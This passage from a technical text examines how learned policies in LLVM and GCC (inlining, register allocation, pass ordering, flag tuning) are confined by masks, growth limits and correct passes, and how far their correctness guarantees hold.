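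The last safeguard is a limit on growth. A policy may inline far too much on code unlike its training data. The resulting IR would be correct, but later passes would take longer to process it. In LLVM's current code, the learned inliner records the module's size at the start and updates it after inlining each call. Once the size exceeds 2.0 times its starting value, the inliner stops running the model for the rest of the module and inlines only the calls that the programmer has required it to inline. Engineers can change this factor with a compiler option.

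The earlier example of thirty functions, each calling the next one twice, shows how the limit works. Suppose each function has ten instructions, other modules may use any of the functions, and the network approves every call. The module starts with 300 instructions, so the limit is 600. The inliner begins near the end of the chain and expands the twenty-ninth function to 28 instructions, the twenty-eighth to 64 and the twenty-seventh to 136. Inlining one call in the twenty-sixth then adds 135 more, which brings the total to 633, and the inliner stops. No function contains more than eight copies of the last one, whereas without the limit the first function would contain hundreds of millions.

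The limit is rough. The option's description refers to expected machine code size, but according to the header file *MLInlineAdvisor.h*, the inliner counts IR instructions. It also doesn't subtract what clean-up passes remove between one function and the next, so it may stop before the module has actually doubled. A useless policy can still nearly double a module before reaching the limit. The limit protects compile time more than the size of the compiled program.

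The learned inliner is under tighter control than the hand-written one in this one respect. *approaches to the inliner blowing up* (2026), a discussion on LLVM's forum, says the ordinary inliner can also make code grow exponentially and describes its lack of a global cost budget as a fundamental flaw. Machine learning is not the source of the danger, but engineers have a stronger reason to limit a policy when they can't inspect how it makes decisions.

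### New features and models since 2021

In the 2026 development version of LLVM, *InlineModelFeatureMaps.h* contains 13 general features (the original 11 and two about functions that also exist in another module) and 25 from the hand-written heuristic. Most of those 25 are the separate penalties and bonuses that the heuristic adds up to estimate the cost of a call, and one is the threshold with which it compares the sum. A network with these inputs can learn to weigh each part of the heuristic differently. An older model can run without using features added after it was trained, so engineers can add features first and retrain later.

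Two optional inputs represent the code itself as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar pieces of code. IR2Vec produces them from a vocabulary of about 64 embeddings, learned in advance, for the kinds of instructions, data types and operands in LLVM's IR. The compiler looks up the entries for a function's instructions and combines them, without running a second neural network. Trofin and colleagues had considered embeddings in 2021 but rejected them for the time being because of the extra computation.

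VenkataKeerthy (2025), in *Enhancing MLGO Inlining with IR2Vec Embeddings*, compared two policies trained on about 50,000 modules from a program that runs in Google's data centres. One used the existing features, and the other also used embeddings of the caller and callee. The baseline was `-Os`, a setting that reduces size less aggressively than `-Oz`. The table gives the amount of machine code in megabytes:

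| Program | Hand-written heuristic | Learned, existing features | Learned, with embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal program 1 | 121.3 | 117.1 | 116.1 |
| Internal program 2 | 721.7 | 714.5 | 698.5 |
| Clang | 116.0 | 113.5 | 111.6 |
| opt | 101.9 | 103.0 | 99.1 |

In the last row, the policy without embeddings made `opt`, LLVM's tool for running passes on IR, about 1 percent larger than the hand-written heuristic did. It made the other three programs smaller, but nothing in the design prevents a policy from making some programs larger. With embeddings, the policy beat the heuristic on all four, by 2.8 to 4.3 percent. The gain over the existing features was smaller, 0.9 to 3.8 percent, and for the first internal program it disappeared when VenkataKeerthy measured the whole file instead of just the machine code.

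The June 2025 patch *Integrating IR2Vec with MLInliner* (2025) connected the embeddings to the learned inliner, where they are off by default. Slides from LLVM (2025) list IR2Vec as part of the main project by October, along with a version for the lower-level code that register allocation works on. The embeddings do not affect legality, because the network still outputs only a yes-or-no decision.

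How models get into the compiler is also changing. An ordinary build of LLVM contains no learned inliner. According to the documentation, adding one requires supplying a model and installing TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, which translates the model into machine code during the build. LLVM's developers are replacing this step with EmitC, which uses LLVM's own tools to turn a model into C++ source code. *Add TOSA -> EmitC tests for MLGO mock models* (Ghiban, July 2026) proposes the first tests for it, using small stand-in models. Patches by Mandalapu (2026), in an otherwise unrelated pull request, *Implement `execle`*, would let one compiler contain several models and choose among them with an option. The default would remain the hand-written heuristic.

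Trofin (2026), in *mlgo AOT*, suggests going further by storing the weights in a separate file that the compiler could load when it starts. LLVM could then come with a network design good enough for most purposes, and users could train their own weights with evolution strategies, without machine-learning software. This would loosen one of the original safeguards, which is that the compiler version determines the model. Two people with the same compiler could then get different programs from the same source code, so they would also have to keep track of the weights file. Even untrusted weights should not cause a miscompilation, provided that the code that reads the file is sound.

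Google maintains MLGO set-ups for at least two big projects, the Chrome browser and the Fuchsia operating system. *MLGO: Open evaluation and new onboarding doc on LLVM* (2025) includes notes from a November 2025 developers' meeting that mention both. The participants wanted a public benchmark that is easy to run, because the existing options don't suit outsiders. Chrome is awkward for LLVM developers to build, and people outside Google can't easily verify that its smaller code is no slower. Much of the evidence for learned inlining, including two of the four programs in the table above, comes from software that only Google can compile. This weakens the case for the performance gains, although the source code for the legality checks is public.

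LLVM can limit the risk to speed with an option, off by default, that lets the model make decisions only inside functions that a profile of earlier runs marks as cold, or rarely executed. The hand-written heuristic handles all other functions, even after the module reaches its growth limit. Without a profile, the compiler could use predicted branch probabilities, like those of Rotem and Cummins, to estimate which code is cold. Trofin and colleagues also assume that recorded profiles will be available for their planned inliner for speed. If that inliner used predicted profiles instead, one learned prediction would depend on another, and errors could add up.

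The documentation lists a learned replacement for only one other heuristic, a part of register allocation, where the aim is speed. The original proposal, *MLGO Regalloc* (Brevdo, Li and colleagues, 2021), reported that some data-centre applications handled 0.3 to 1.5 percent more queries per second. Restricting the model to legal choices is harder here than in inlining, because it has to choose from a list of candidates, some of which may be illegal.

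## Learned register allocation and the masking of illegal choices

A program stays correct whether or not the compiler inlines a legal call, but most ways of assigning values to registers break it. Suppose a function has 12 values in use at the same moment, on a processor with 14 free registers. There are 14¹² ways to give each value a register, and only 14!/2! of them, about one in 1,300, give every value its own. Many functions have hundreds of values, so a policy that chose registers at random would almost never produce a working program.

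The legal options also change after every step. Once a value has a register, no other value in use at the same time can have it. The compiler therefore needs an action mask that it updates after each decision. A mask that is one step out of date may mark a register as free when the compiler has just assigned it to another value.

### The legal registers for a value

*RL4ReAl* (VenkataKeerthy, Jain and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning for nearly all of register allocation in LLVM and relies on masks to keep the result correct. It works on one function at a time. A value's live range runs from the instruction that computes it to the last one that uses it, and two values interfere if their live ranges overlap. As in CompCert's allocator, the compiler builds a graph whose edges join values that interfere, and colours each node with a register.

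Some registers are spoken for before allocation begins. For example, the 32-bit division instruction on x86, the usual desktop processor family, takes the number to be divided from the registers `eax` and `edx` and leaves its results there. For every remaining value v, a register has to satisfy three constraints:

- **Type.** The register must be of the kind that v needs, such as a 32-bit general-purpose register.
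- **Congruence.** Some register names refer to parts of the same physical register. On x86, `al`, `ah`, `ax`, `eax` and `rax` all overlap, so if a value in use at the same time occupies `al`, then v cannot have `eax`.
- **Interference.** No neighbour of v in the graph may already have the register.

The legal registers for v are those in all three sets:

χ(v) = χᵀ(v) ∩ χᶜ(v) ∩ χᴵ(v)

If χ(v) is empty, the allocator can put v in memory. It can also split v's live range in two, so that each part can use a different register. VenkataKeerthy and colleagues illustrate this with a program that sets `i` to 0, `x` to 10 and `y` to 20, divides `y` by `x`, adds one to `i` and prints the results. They write that three registers are too few for this program, but are enough if the allocator splits `i` at the fifth instruction. As printed, the program seems to need more than three even after the split,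 because at the division it still needs `i`, `x` and `y`, and the division itself occupies `eax` and `edx`.

A slightly different program shows the effect they have in mind. Suppose the processor has only `eax`, `ecx` and `edx`, and the program does the following:

1. Compute `i`.
2. Shift `a` by `c` binary places. The ordinary x86 shift instruction takes the number of places from `ecx`.
3. Store the result in memory.
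4. Load `n` and divide it by `i`, which occupies `eax` and `edx`.

This program never needs more than three registers at once. But `i` is in use during the shift, which rules out `ecx`, and during the division, which rules out `eax` and `edx`:

χ(i) = {eax, ecx, edx} \ {eax, ecx, edx} = ∅

Without a split, `i` has to go to memory. If `i` is split after the shift into i′ and i″, and `a` is in `eax`, then χ(i′) = {edx} and χ(i″) = {ecx}, so three registers are enough. The program needs one extra instruction to copy `i` from `edx` to `ecx`, which is faster than a store and a load. The split only lets `i` change registers halfway; it doesn't reduce the number of values in use at any moment.

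### Four agents and their options

RL4ReAL divides the work among four neural networks, called agents, each with its own policy:

1. The node selector picks a value that has no register yet.
2. The task selector decides whether to colour this value or split it. Splitting is an option only if the program computes the value and uses it at least once.
3. If the decision is to split, the splitter picks one of the places that use the value. LLVM splits the live range there and sends back the new interferences.
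4. If the decision is to colour, the colouring agent picks a register from χ(v). If χ(v) is empty, the value goes to memory.

The colouring agent cannot put a value in memory while a legal register is free. This rule is stricter than correctness requires, since memory is safe for these values. It also rules out some good decisions, such as saving the last free register for a more important value that comes later.

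The rewards depend on M(v), LLVM's estimate of the overhead of keeping v in memory. The colouring agent gains M(v) if v gets a register and loses M(v) if it doesn't. The splitter's reward is M(v) − M(v′) − M(v″), the reduction in overhead from splitting v into v′ and v″. Every legal register for v earns the same immediate reward, so a poor choice lowers the reward only later, when another value cannot get a register. VenkataKeerthy and colleagues trained one model on only these local rewards. A second model also received a global reward for each function, which was +10 if LLVM predicted that the code would run at least as fast as code from its default allocator and −10 otherwise.

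Legality is harder to ensure for splitting than for colouring. In code without branches, one copy instruction at the split is enough. With branches, the program may reach the same instruction by two paths, only one of which passes through the split. The value would then be in different registers depending on the path, so the compiler has to insert more copies to bring it back to one place. RL4ReAL inserts them where paths through the split first meet paths that bypass it. VenkataKeerthy and colleagues write that the algorithm's soundness "can easily be proved" but don't give the proof.

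### Eighteen programs and eight failures

For comparison, they used three of LLVM's own allocators. Basic is simple, and PBQP uses a mathematical solver. Greedy, the default at high optimization levels, combines several hand-written heuristics that engineers have tuned for years. The table shows the average running time each allocator saved compared with Basic on x86 programs from the SPEC 2006 and 2017 benchmarks. With Basic, the programs took 333 seconds on average.

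| Allocator | All 18 programs | Without `lbm_r`, `imagick_r` and `nab_r` |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 21.7 s | 5.6 s |
| RL4ReAL, local rewards | 18.7 s | 2.4 s |
| RL4ReAL, local and global rewards | 16.5 s | −1.0 s |
| PBQP | −3.9 s | −4.0 s |

These were good results for a first attempt at learning the whole task, but most of the gain came from three programs on which Greedy did about equally well. On the other fifteen, the model with local rewards saved less than half as much time as Greedy, and the model with the global reward was slightly slower than Basic. Its worst result was on `hmmer`, which took 37.6 seconds longer than with Basic. Further training on that program's most heavily used functions reduced this gap by about 10 seconds. On a 64-bit ARM processor, RL4ReAL saved an average of 18.4 seconds over 16 programs, compared with 19.1 for Greedy.

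Hand-written heuristics can also perform badly. One function in the compression program `bzip2` ran 51 percent slower with Greedy than with Basic, but only 5 percent slower with RL4ReAL.

In the RL4ReAL builds, RL4ReAL allocated registers only for functions whose graphs had between 120 and 500 nodes, and Greedy handled the rest. In SPEC 2017, 31 of the 45 most heavily used functions were in this range. The averages for RL4ReAL and Greedy would probably have been further apart if RL4ReAL had handled every function.

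The eight programs missing from the table matter more to a safety argument than the 18 in it. VenkataKeerthy and colleagues selected 26 programs, but four failed to compile and four failed when run. The team attributes these failures to "engineering and integration issues".

A compilation error is inconvenient but safe. The runtime errors are more serious because the constraints exist to prevent this kind of failure. The paper does not trace the individual errors, so they may have had nothing to do with the networks' choices. Even then, the guarantee would not hold, because the theorem also requires the compiler to carry out each choice correctly. A program can therefore be wrong even when the masks are mathematically correct.

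RL4ReAL adds a lot of code that can break this requirement. The agents run in a separate Python program that exchanges messages with LLVM. They keep their own copy of the interference graph, update it after every split, and return the complete list of registers at the end. If the copy lacks an edge, the mask will allow a register that another value is using. If LLVM attaches the answer to the wrong value, even a perfect choice produces incorrect code. All of this code is outside the neural networks and belongs to the trusted base.

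A checker could catch many of these faults before anyone ran the program. Checking only that neighbours have different registers would not be enough, because an allocation could pass that test and still be missing a copy after a split. The checker in CompCert traces where each value has to be, so it would reject such an allocation. A checker like this would turn runtime errors from bad allocations into compilation errors, whether the fault was in the model, the mask or the messages between the two programs.

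VenkataKeerthy and colleagues preferred masking illegal choices to correcting them afterwards. They contrast RL4ReAL with earlier work by Das and others, in which a neural network proposed a colouring that could contain conflicts and a separate correction phase removed them. Masking avoids spending training time on illegal colourings, but it doesn't protect against errors that happen after the choice, whereas a correction phase examines the finished colouring.

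### One decision inside Greedy

MLGO's register allocation policy has a much narrower task. LLVM's Greedy allocator takes live ranges from a queue and looks for a free register for each. If none is free, it may evict values that already have a register, taking the register away from them and putting them back in the queue. Evicting a value that the program rarely uses can make room for one that a busy loop reads.

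The model only chooses which register to clear, or recommends clearing none. Greedy evicts every value in the way, assigns the register, and does all the splitting and spilling with its usual code. Because the model doesn't return a complete allocation, much less new code could go wrong than in RL4ReAL.

In the 2026 development version of LLVM's *MLRegAllocEvictAdvisor.cpp*, the model's input has up to 32 positions for registers and one more for the value that needs a register. Choosing this last position means evicting nothing. For each position the model receives 20 numbers, such as how often the program reads the values there and how long their live ranges are. One of the 20 is the weight that the hand-written heuristic uses, so this network too builds on human analysis. The model also receives one number for how much of the queue is left, which makes 661 in total. For training, LLVM scores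 the finished code using the estimated frequency of each basic block instead of timing the program.

Another of the 20 numbers is the mask. LLVM sets it to 1 for a register that the model may choose and leaves it at 0 for the rest. A register stays at 0 in the following cases:

- The processor or the calling convention requires it for something else during the live range.
- Greedy has marked one of the values in it as fixed or finished, so eviction is not allowed.
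- Too many values would have to leave. LLVM has an adjustable cutoff for this, which the hand-written heuristic also uses.
- Evicting one of the values would break the rules that stop endless eviction, described below.

LLVM's documentation gives the ban on evicting an unevictable live range as an example of a decision that the model doesn't make because correctness depends on it. The last two cases mainly limit compile time. They can hide a legal option, which sacrifices some speed but is safe as long as at least one option remains when Greedy must have a register.

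The code that builds the mask repeats the legality checks from the hand-written heuristic instead of sharing them. According to a comment in the file, sharing them might make the code more complex. But a developer who corrects a check in one place has to remember to correct it in the other.

### What happens if the model picks a masked register

LLVM builds the mask but relies on the model to return a position marked 1, an arrangement that a comment in the source describes as a "contract". LLVM has no fallback for an illegal answer and checks for one only with assertions, which are debugging checks that stop the compiler if a condition is false. Release builds of LLVM normally leave assertions out to save time.

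In LLVM's list, masked registers keep the value 0, which means "no register". Judging from the source code, if the model picked one of them with assertions disabled, LLVM would first use this 0 when updating its eviction counts, which the code isn't designed for. It would then return "no register", as if the model had recommended evicting nothing. In most cases this would probably do no harm.

The second case is a value that cannot go to memory, for example because the compiler created it to load something from memory. If such a value can get a register only by evicting another value, LLVM masks the last position, which means evicting nothing. If the model chose that position, Greedy would have no register for a value that must have one, and compilation would presumably fail.

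An answer outside the list is the most dangerous. If the model returned 50, LLVM would read past the end of a 33-entry list and might treat whatever it found there as a register, so the compiler could crash or produce incorrect code. The learned inliner doesn't have this risk because it only answers yes or no.

By the definition used so far, the model is a confined heuristic only if its masking step works. That step belongs to the trusted base, even if the rest of the network doesn't. If the mask is a fixed last step that removes the illegal positions before the highest score is chosen, bad network weights would lead to bad choices among the legal registers, but not to illegal ones. One exception might be network weights or inputs that turn the scores into "not a number". Values that cannot go to memory have infinite spill weight, and an earlier copy of LLVM's *MLRegAllocEvictAdvisor.cpp*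 could produce "not a number" by dividing infinity by infinity when it scaled this input. The current code uses 1 instead.

Both the model and the mask have broken this contract during development. In July 2022, according to LLVM's commit history, an automatically generated test model that was supposed to return the first position marked 1 sometimes returned a masked position. In the other case, the mask was wrong. Trofin's *[mlgo][regalloc] Fix register masking* corrected code that treated unused positions as valid when there were fewer than 32 registers to consider. Assertions caught both errors, but they can do so only in builds that include them.

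LLVM now checks for a related problem even in release builds, and stops compilation with an error message if a function needs more register positions than the model's input has. Checking the model's answer in the same way would take a few comparisons per decision, which is negligible next to running a neural network. If the answer were invalid, LLVM could use the hand-written policy instead of stopping, because the learned policy already keeps a copy of it for a related decision that the model wasn't trained to make.

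### Preventing endless eviction

Evicted values return to the queue and may evict others, so a bad policy could make Greedy loop forever. LLVM prevents this with cascade numbers. When one value evicts another, the evicted value takes the evicting value's number, and a value can normally evict only values with lower numbers. If A evicts B, both have the same number, so B cannot evict A.

With n live ranges there are at most n different numbers, and a value's number rises each time Greedy evicts it, so the process ends after at most about n² evictions. This limit ignores the new live ranges that splitting creates. It also ignores urgent cases, in which a value that cannot go to memory may break the rule. The rule guarantees that Greedy will finish but does not guarantee that it will finish soon, since the limit for a function with 5,000 live ranges is 25 million evictions.

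Grossman (2024), in *[MLGO] Add Threshold to Prevent Pathological Compile Time Cases*, reported that a newly deployed model had evicted values back and forth in some programs, which took up a lot of compile time. As a stopgap, Grossman added a limit based on the cascade number. But this number is a poor measure of how often Greedy has evicted a value, so the limit could mask every occupied register and leave the new value without one. In January 2025, LLVM's *[MLGO] Count LR Evictions Rather than Relying on Cascade* replaced that limit with one based on the number of evictions.

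The default limit is now 100 evictions per live range, after which LLVM masks any register that holds the value. Urgent cases are again exempt, because Greedy has to find a register for them. For the function with 5,000 live ranges, the maximum falls from 25 million evictions to about half a million. A comment in the source justifies the limit on the grounds that the model "could be adversarial". This is a sensible assumption even if no one suspects the model of bad intentions, because the model in Grossman's report was an ordinary one that engineers had trained and released, and it still produced an inefficient pattern that the cascade rule allowed.

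The patch that introduced the new limit did not include a regression test. The problem appears only in very large functions, and a small test that reproduced it would easily break when other parts of the compiler changed. Safeguards for learned policies are generally hard to test, because they may matter only in situations that a particular model creates and that a test suite doesn't contain.

### Use in production and newer work

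In 2021, Brevdo and colleagues reported production gains of up to 1.5 percent on selected Google applications. The builds already used recorded profiles and optimization across modules, so the learned policy improved code that was already optimized. A 1 percent gain can save a lot of money in a large data centre, but the figures don't show what a typical program would gain. Grossman's report shows that a model was still in production three years later.

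The current development version of LLVM lets users choose among its built-in eviction models but still uses the hand-written heuristic by default. LLVM's embeddings for machine-level code, MIR2Vec, come from RL4ReAL. Developers can now use them in other learned back-end heuristics without adopting RL4ReAL's separate Python program.

*VeriLocc* (2025) uses a large language model for register allocation across processor architectures. A language model that writes a whole allocation can go wrong in far more ways than a model that picks from 33 positions. Each register it assigns changes which registers are legal for the remaining values, so a single mask at the end of the network would not be enough. The compiler would have to update the mask while the model was writing, or check the finished allocation as CompCert does.

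## Learned ordering of compiler passes, and how far the passes can be trusted

A policy that orders passes needs no action mask, because LLVM can run any of its passes on any valid IR. Each pass checks where its transformation is legal and leaves the program unchanged if there is no such place. Cummins, Wasti and colleagues (2021), in *CompilerGym*, used this property to build a training environment in which every action is a whole pass. The policy can choose from 124 LLVM passes and run them in any order, any number of times.

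In terms of the theorem, the legal set L(s) contains s and the result of running each pass on s, so the policy is a confined heuristic if every pass preserves semantics. This premise covers a lot of code, since all 124 passes must be correct, including on whatever IR the other passes produce.

### One episode in CompilerGym

CompilerGym has the same interface as OpenAI Gym, a library researchers also use to train policies to play video games. The user chooses a program to compile, a description of it that the policy will receive, and a reward. An episode starts with a reset, which loads the unoptimized program. At each step the policy picks a pass, and the environment runs it and returns the new description and the reward.

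Suppose the program consists of the functions `price` and `total` from the C example at the start, and the reward is the number of IR instructions removed. Without the clumsy memory accesses that Clang first produces, the two functions have 11 instructions. The table shows a short episode, simplified so that each pass does only its own job. (LLVM's real inliner already simplifies some code while copying it.)

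| Action | Instructions left | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Replace variables known to be constant | 11 | 0 |
| Inline calls | 9 | 2 |
| Replace variables known to be constant | 8 | 1 |
| Delete unreachable code and merge blocks | 3 | 5 |
| Replace instructions with cheaper ones | 3 | 0 |

Replacing constants earns a reward only after inlining. The rewards add up to 8, the difference between the program's size at the start and at the end, so a policy can benefit from a step that doesn't shrink the program, or even enlarges it, if that step prepares for a bigger reduction later. The last pass turns the multiplication into a shift, which may make the program faster but earns no reward because the number of instructions stays the same.

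The policy can work from a summary of the program instead of the program itself. One available summary, Autophase, consists of 56 numbers, such as how many branches, multiplications and zeros the IR contains. These numbers are not enough to determine what the program computes. That would be a serious problem if the policy had to judge whether a transformation is legal, but it doesn't have to.

An episode has no natural end, so someone has to decide when to stop. CompilerGym runs the compiler in a separate process, so training can continue if a pass crashes or never finishes. Users can base the reward on machine code size or running time instead of the number of IR instructions.

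GCC does not let its users reorder passes, so the policy in CompilerGym's GCC environment sets options instead. Cummins and colleagues count 502 options in GCC 11.2. Of these, 242 are flags that the policy can switch on, switch off or leave alone, and 260 are parameters, most of which take a number. Together they give about 10⁴⁴⁶¹ configurations. The reward is the size of the assembly or object code, so training does not involve running the compiled program.

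### The 2021 experiments

There is room for improvement over the standard orders. Cummins and colleagues gave several search methods an hour for each of 23 benchmark programs. The best of them, Nevergrad, found sequences that beat `-Oz` by a factor of 1.083 in code size. They define this factor as

ratio = (IR instructions with `-Oz`) / (IR instructions with the new sequence)

A ratio above 1 means the new sequence gives smaller code, and 1.083 means 7.7 percent fewer instructions, since 1/1.083 = 0.923. The averages are geometric means, so a program that doubles in size and one that halves cancel out.

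An hour of searching per program is too slow for everyday compilation. A trained policy could avoid most of that searching by recognizing the kind of program it is given. Cummins and colleagues trained policies with four reinforcement-learning algorithms, for 100,000 episodes each, on random C programs generated by Csmith. Each episode had 45 steps, and the policies chose from 42 of the 124 passes. The team then tested the policies on 50 programs from each of 14 collections. The table gives some of the results for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which MLGO also used.

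| Test programs | Ratio | Code size compared with `-Oz` |
|---|---|---|
| Csmith (new programs) | 1.245 | 20% smaller |
| CHStone | 1.014 | 1% smaller |
| Linux kernel | 0.995 | 0.5% larger |
| cBench | 0.964 | 4% larger |
| POJ-104 | 0.801 | 25% larger |
| llvm-stress | 0.097 | 10 times as large |

The policy did very well on the kind of program it was trained on, but roughly matched or fell behind `-Oz` on almost everything else. Its worst result was on programs from llvm-stress, a tool that generates random IR for testing LLVM. Perhaps most of that random code doesn't affect the program's output, and the policy's sequences lacked the passes that `-Oz` uses to delete it. The other three algorithms scored between 0.49 and 0.84 on llvm-stress after the same training, so the tenfold growth was not inevitable. The growth doesn't violate the guarantee, because the guarantee doesn't cover size.

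PPO policies did not beat `-Oz` on real code even when they were trained on it. Policies trained on GitHub programs produced code about 2 percent larger than `-Oz` did on other GitHub programs, and policies trained on TensorFlow code came within 0.2 percent of `-Oz` on other TensorFlow code. There may have been more left to gain on Csmith's random programs because they are unlike the code people write, whereas engineers had already tuned `-Oz` on programs like those from GitHub and TensorFlow.

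These were early experiments with a research tool. VenkataKeerthy, Gorantla and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Next 700 ML-Enabled Compiler Optimizations* that CompilerGym controls LLVM from the outside, through a Python program that calls the compiler, which makes it hard to deploy a trained policy to ordinary users. This design also suits phase ordering much better than inlining or register allocation, where the model has to exchange information with the compiler in the middle of a pass.

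### Language models that write pass lists

Newer systems give the same task to language models. *Compiler-R1* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to choose from 124 LLVM passes and `-Oz` itself. The model receives the 56 Autophase numbers and the program's instruction count, writes a list of passes, and calls a tool that runs the list and compares the result with `-Oz`. If the list is no better, the model should call a second tool, which uses conventional search to look for a better one. If that fails too, the model should recommend plain `-Oz`.

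Pan and colleagues trained the model first on 800 worked examples of this procedure, then by reinforcement learning on about 19,000 episodes. Their largest model, with seven billion parameters, produced code with an average of 8.46 percent fewer instructions than `-Oz` across seven collections of programs and took 26 seconds per program. OpenTuner, a conventional search tool, achieved a 6.09 percent reduction in 200 seconds. This is a clear advance on 2021, when no policy did well on such a range of programs.

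It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the model's own choices. When a model of the same size wrote a list of passes without using tools, the compiled code had about 15 percent more instructions than with `-Oz` on the first attempt, and 4.66 percent fewer when Pan and colleagues took the best of 40 attempts. Measuring the results and discarding the bad ones therefore matters a lot. The three-billion-parameter version of Compiler-R1 followed the prescribed procedure for only 46 percent of the test programs, because it sometimes skipped the measurement and went straight to the search tool. It still reduced the instruction count more than the smallest version, which followed the procedure 83 percent of the time.

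That shortcut did not affect correctness, because the final answer was still only a list of passes. But a language model can write any text, so it is limited to choosing passes only if the code that reads its answer accepts only permitted passes. Compiler-R1 falls back to `-Oz` if the answer is missing or unreadable. *AwareCompiler* (2025), a similar system, prompts the model for a list of passes and lets it send optimization flags to a tool that counts instructions. Such a tool should check every entry against a fixed list of permitted passes. LLVM's `opt` also accepts options that load a plugin or write to a file, so a tool that pasted the model's text into a command line would let the model do much more than order passes.

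*The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 159 studies, calls this design "LLM as selector". It credits the design with "inherent safety and control" because the model chooses from actions that people have defined, and it says the resulting transformation is guaranteed to be valid if the model's selection is valid. However, the model cannot discover optimizations outside that set. The survey also covers CompilerDream, which learns a "world model" of the optimization space to predict the effects of the available choices and guide a search. A false prediction wastes time or leads to a poor sequence. Zhao, Xia and Wang (2025), in *Leveraging Compilation Statistics for Compiler Phase Ordering*, save time by using statistics that the compiler records about its passes to reject sequences unlikely to be profitable.

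The survey's guarantee requires correct passes as well as a valid selection. Compiler-R1 uses the passes of LLVM 10, a 2020 release that was ten major versions old when Pan and colleagues published their results. They also took their programs from CompilerGym's collections, so this kind of research uses CompilerGym more as a fixed benchmark than as an up-to-date compiler. LLVM's developers have since fixed bugs in those passes and presumably introduced others, so evidence about how effective or safe a sequence is in LLVM 10 may not apply to the version people use today.

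### What CompilerGym checks

Cummins and colleagues checked the passes with CompilerGym, which can save the list of actions in an episode and replay it to see whether the result is the same. Replaying exposed a fault in `gvn-sink`, an LLVM pass that sorted a list of basic blocks by their addresses in the compiler's memory. These addresses can change between runs, so the same input could produce different outputs. Both outputs may have been correct, in which case the fault did not break refinement, but it made results impossible to reproduce. Cummins and colleagues removed the pass.

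CompilerGym uses differential testing to look for miscompilations. It compiles a program in more than one way, runs the versions on the same inputs and compares their behaviour. A difference points to a compiler bug only if the program has no undefined behaviour, so CompilerGym also supports LLVM's sanitizers, which add runtime checks for memory errors, conflicts between threads and undefined behaviour.

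These tests need a program that can run, and most of CompilerGym's programs can't. About 90 percent of its roughly 1.15 million fixed benchmarks come from AnghaBench, a collection of C code made compilable for studying code size. At first, CompilerGym could measure running times only for the 23 programs in cBench and for programs generated by Csmith. CompilerGym can therefore reward a policy for reducing the number of instructions in any program, but the correctness check covers only a small fraction of them.

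### An option that changes the arithmetic

The GCC environment breaks the theorem's premise even if GCC has no bugs, because one of its actions selects `-Ofast`. According to GCC's *Options That Control Optimization*, this level disregards strict standards compliance and includes optimizations that are not valid for every standard-compliant program. Among other options, it turns on `-ffast-math`.

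With `-ffast-math`, the compiler may treat floating-point numbers as if they obeyed the rules of ordinary algebra. They don't, because the computer rounds after every operation. Take a = 10²⁰, b = −10²⁰ and c = 1, stored in the usual 64-bit format:

(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1

a + (b + c) = 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ = 0

In the second line, b + c rounds back to −10²⁰ because the format has only about 16 significant digits. A compiler that follows the strict rules must add in the order written. With `-ffast-math` it may regroup the sum, for example to add several numbers in parallel, and the program may print 0 instead of 1. The option also lets the compiler assume that "not a number" never occurs, so it may delete a test for that value.

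Many users accept this in exchange for speed. When a user selects `-ffast-math`, the looser rules become part of what the program means, and GCC can preserve that meaning. But a learned policy that selects the flag changes the standard for its own output's correctness. The code that enforces legality can't prevent this, because the flag tells it to apply the looser rules.

*WarmTuner* (Qiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to set 126 GCC flags. The policy learns from earlier tuning records which flags tend to help similar programs, then compiles and runs the new program with groups of eight configurations and shifts towards the faster ones. On average, 30 test programs ran 1.732 times as fast as with `-O3`. The reward for a configuration is this speed-up, or −1 if the program fails to compile or run. It does not depend on whether the program still produces the same results.

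Qiao and colleagues' most striking case is `jacobi-1d`, a small numerical program that repeatedly updates an array of floating-point numbers. With the best configuration, which included `-ffast-math`, it ran 4.94 times as fast as with `-O3`. They say they use `-O3` as the baseline because `-Ofast` may violate international standards, but their policy can select `-ffast-math`, the option that makes `-Ofast` controversial. Some of the gain may therefore come from permission to change the arithmetic, and a programmer could have obtained that part by adding `-ffast-math` to `-O3`.

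The remedy is to remove such options from the list before training. Removing only `-Ofast` would not be enough, since the policy could still turn on `-ffast-math` or the narrower flags it enables. CompilerGym extracts GCC's options automatically from the compiler's help text, which is convenient but means that nobody has to decide whether each option preserves semantics.

### Proved correct, or trusted after testing

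Even a carefully chosen list can still include a pass that fails to preserve a program's meaning. Unlike CompCert's passes, most passes in LLVM and GCC have no machine-checked proof. Their developers trust them because they have reviewed the code, run large test suites and compiled a lot of software, but a test covers only the programs that someone has tried.

Csmith, whose programs served as training data in CompilerGym, is a tool for finding compiler bugs. It generates random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour, so if the same program gives different results under two compilers, at least one compiler is wrong. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs after using Csmith for three years. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for some.

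Compilers have improved since then. In 2019 John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, ran a million Csmith tests on LLVM overnight without finding a crash or a miscompilation. But LLVM may have become resistant to the kind of program that Csmith generates, and other methods still find bugs. Kwon, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization-Directed Fuzzing for Continuous Translation Validation*, reported 55 miscompilations in LLVM in 2024 alone. Their tool picks one optimization at a time and generates programs that are likely to trigger it. It then uses a translation validator such as Alive2, which tries to prove that the new IR refines the old. Unlike differential testing, this can reveal a miscompilation even if nobody has found an input on which the program goes wrong.

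Kwon and colleagues also found that Alive2's definition of `frem`, the instruction that computes the remainder of a floating-point division, differed from LLVM's. A checker like Alive2 adds a safeguard, but it needs an accurate model of what every instruction means, and people make mistakes in writing that model too.

Some miscompilations happen at the standard settings. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (2025) describes a program that should return 0 but returned 143 when LLVM compiled it at `-O3`. After inlining, another pass wrongly simplified an instruction that widens an integer, and the program then computed a wrong memory address. The inlining was legal, but the compiler might have produced a correct program without it, so a choice about profitability can determine whether a user runs into a bug.

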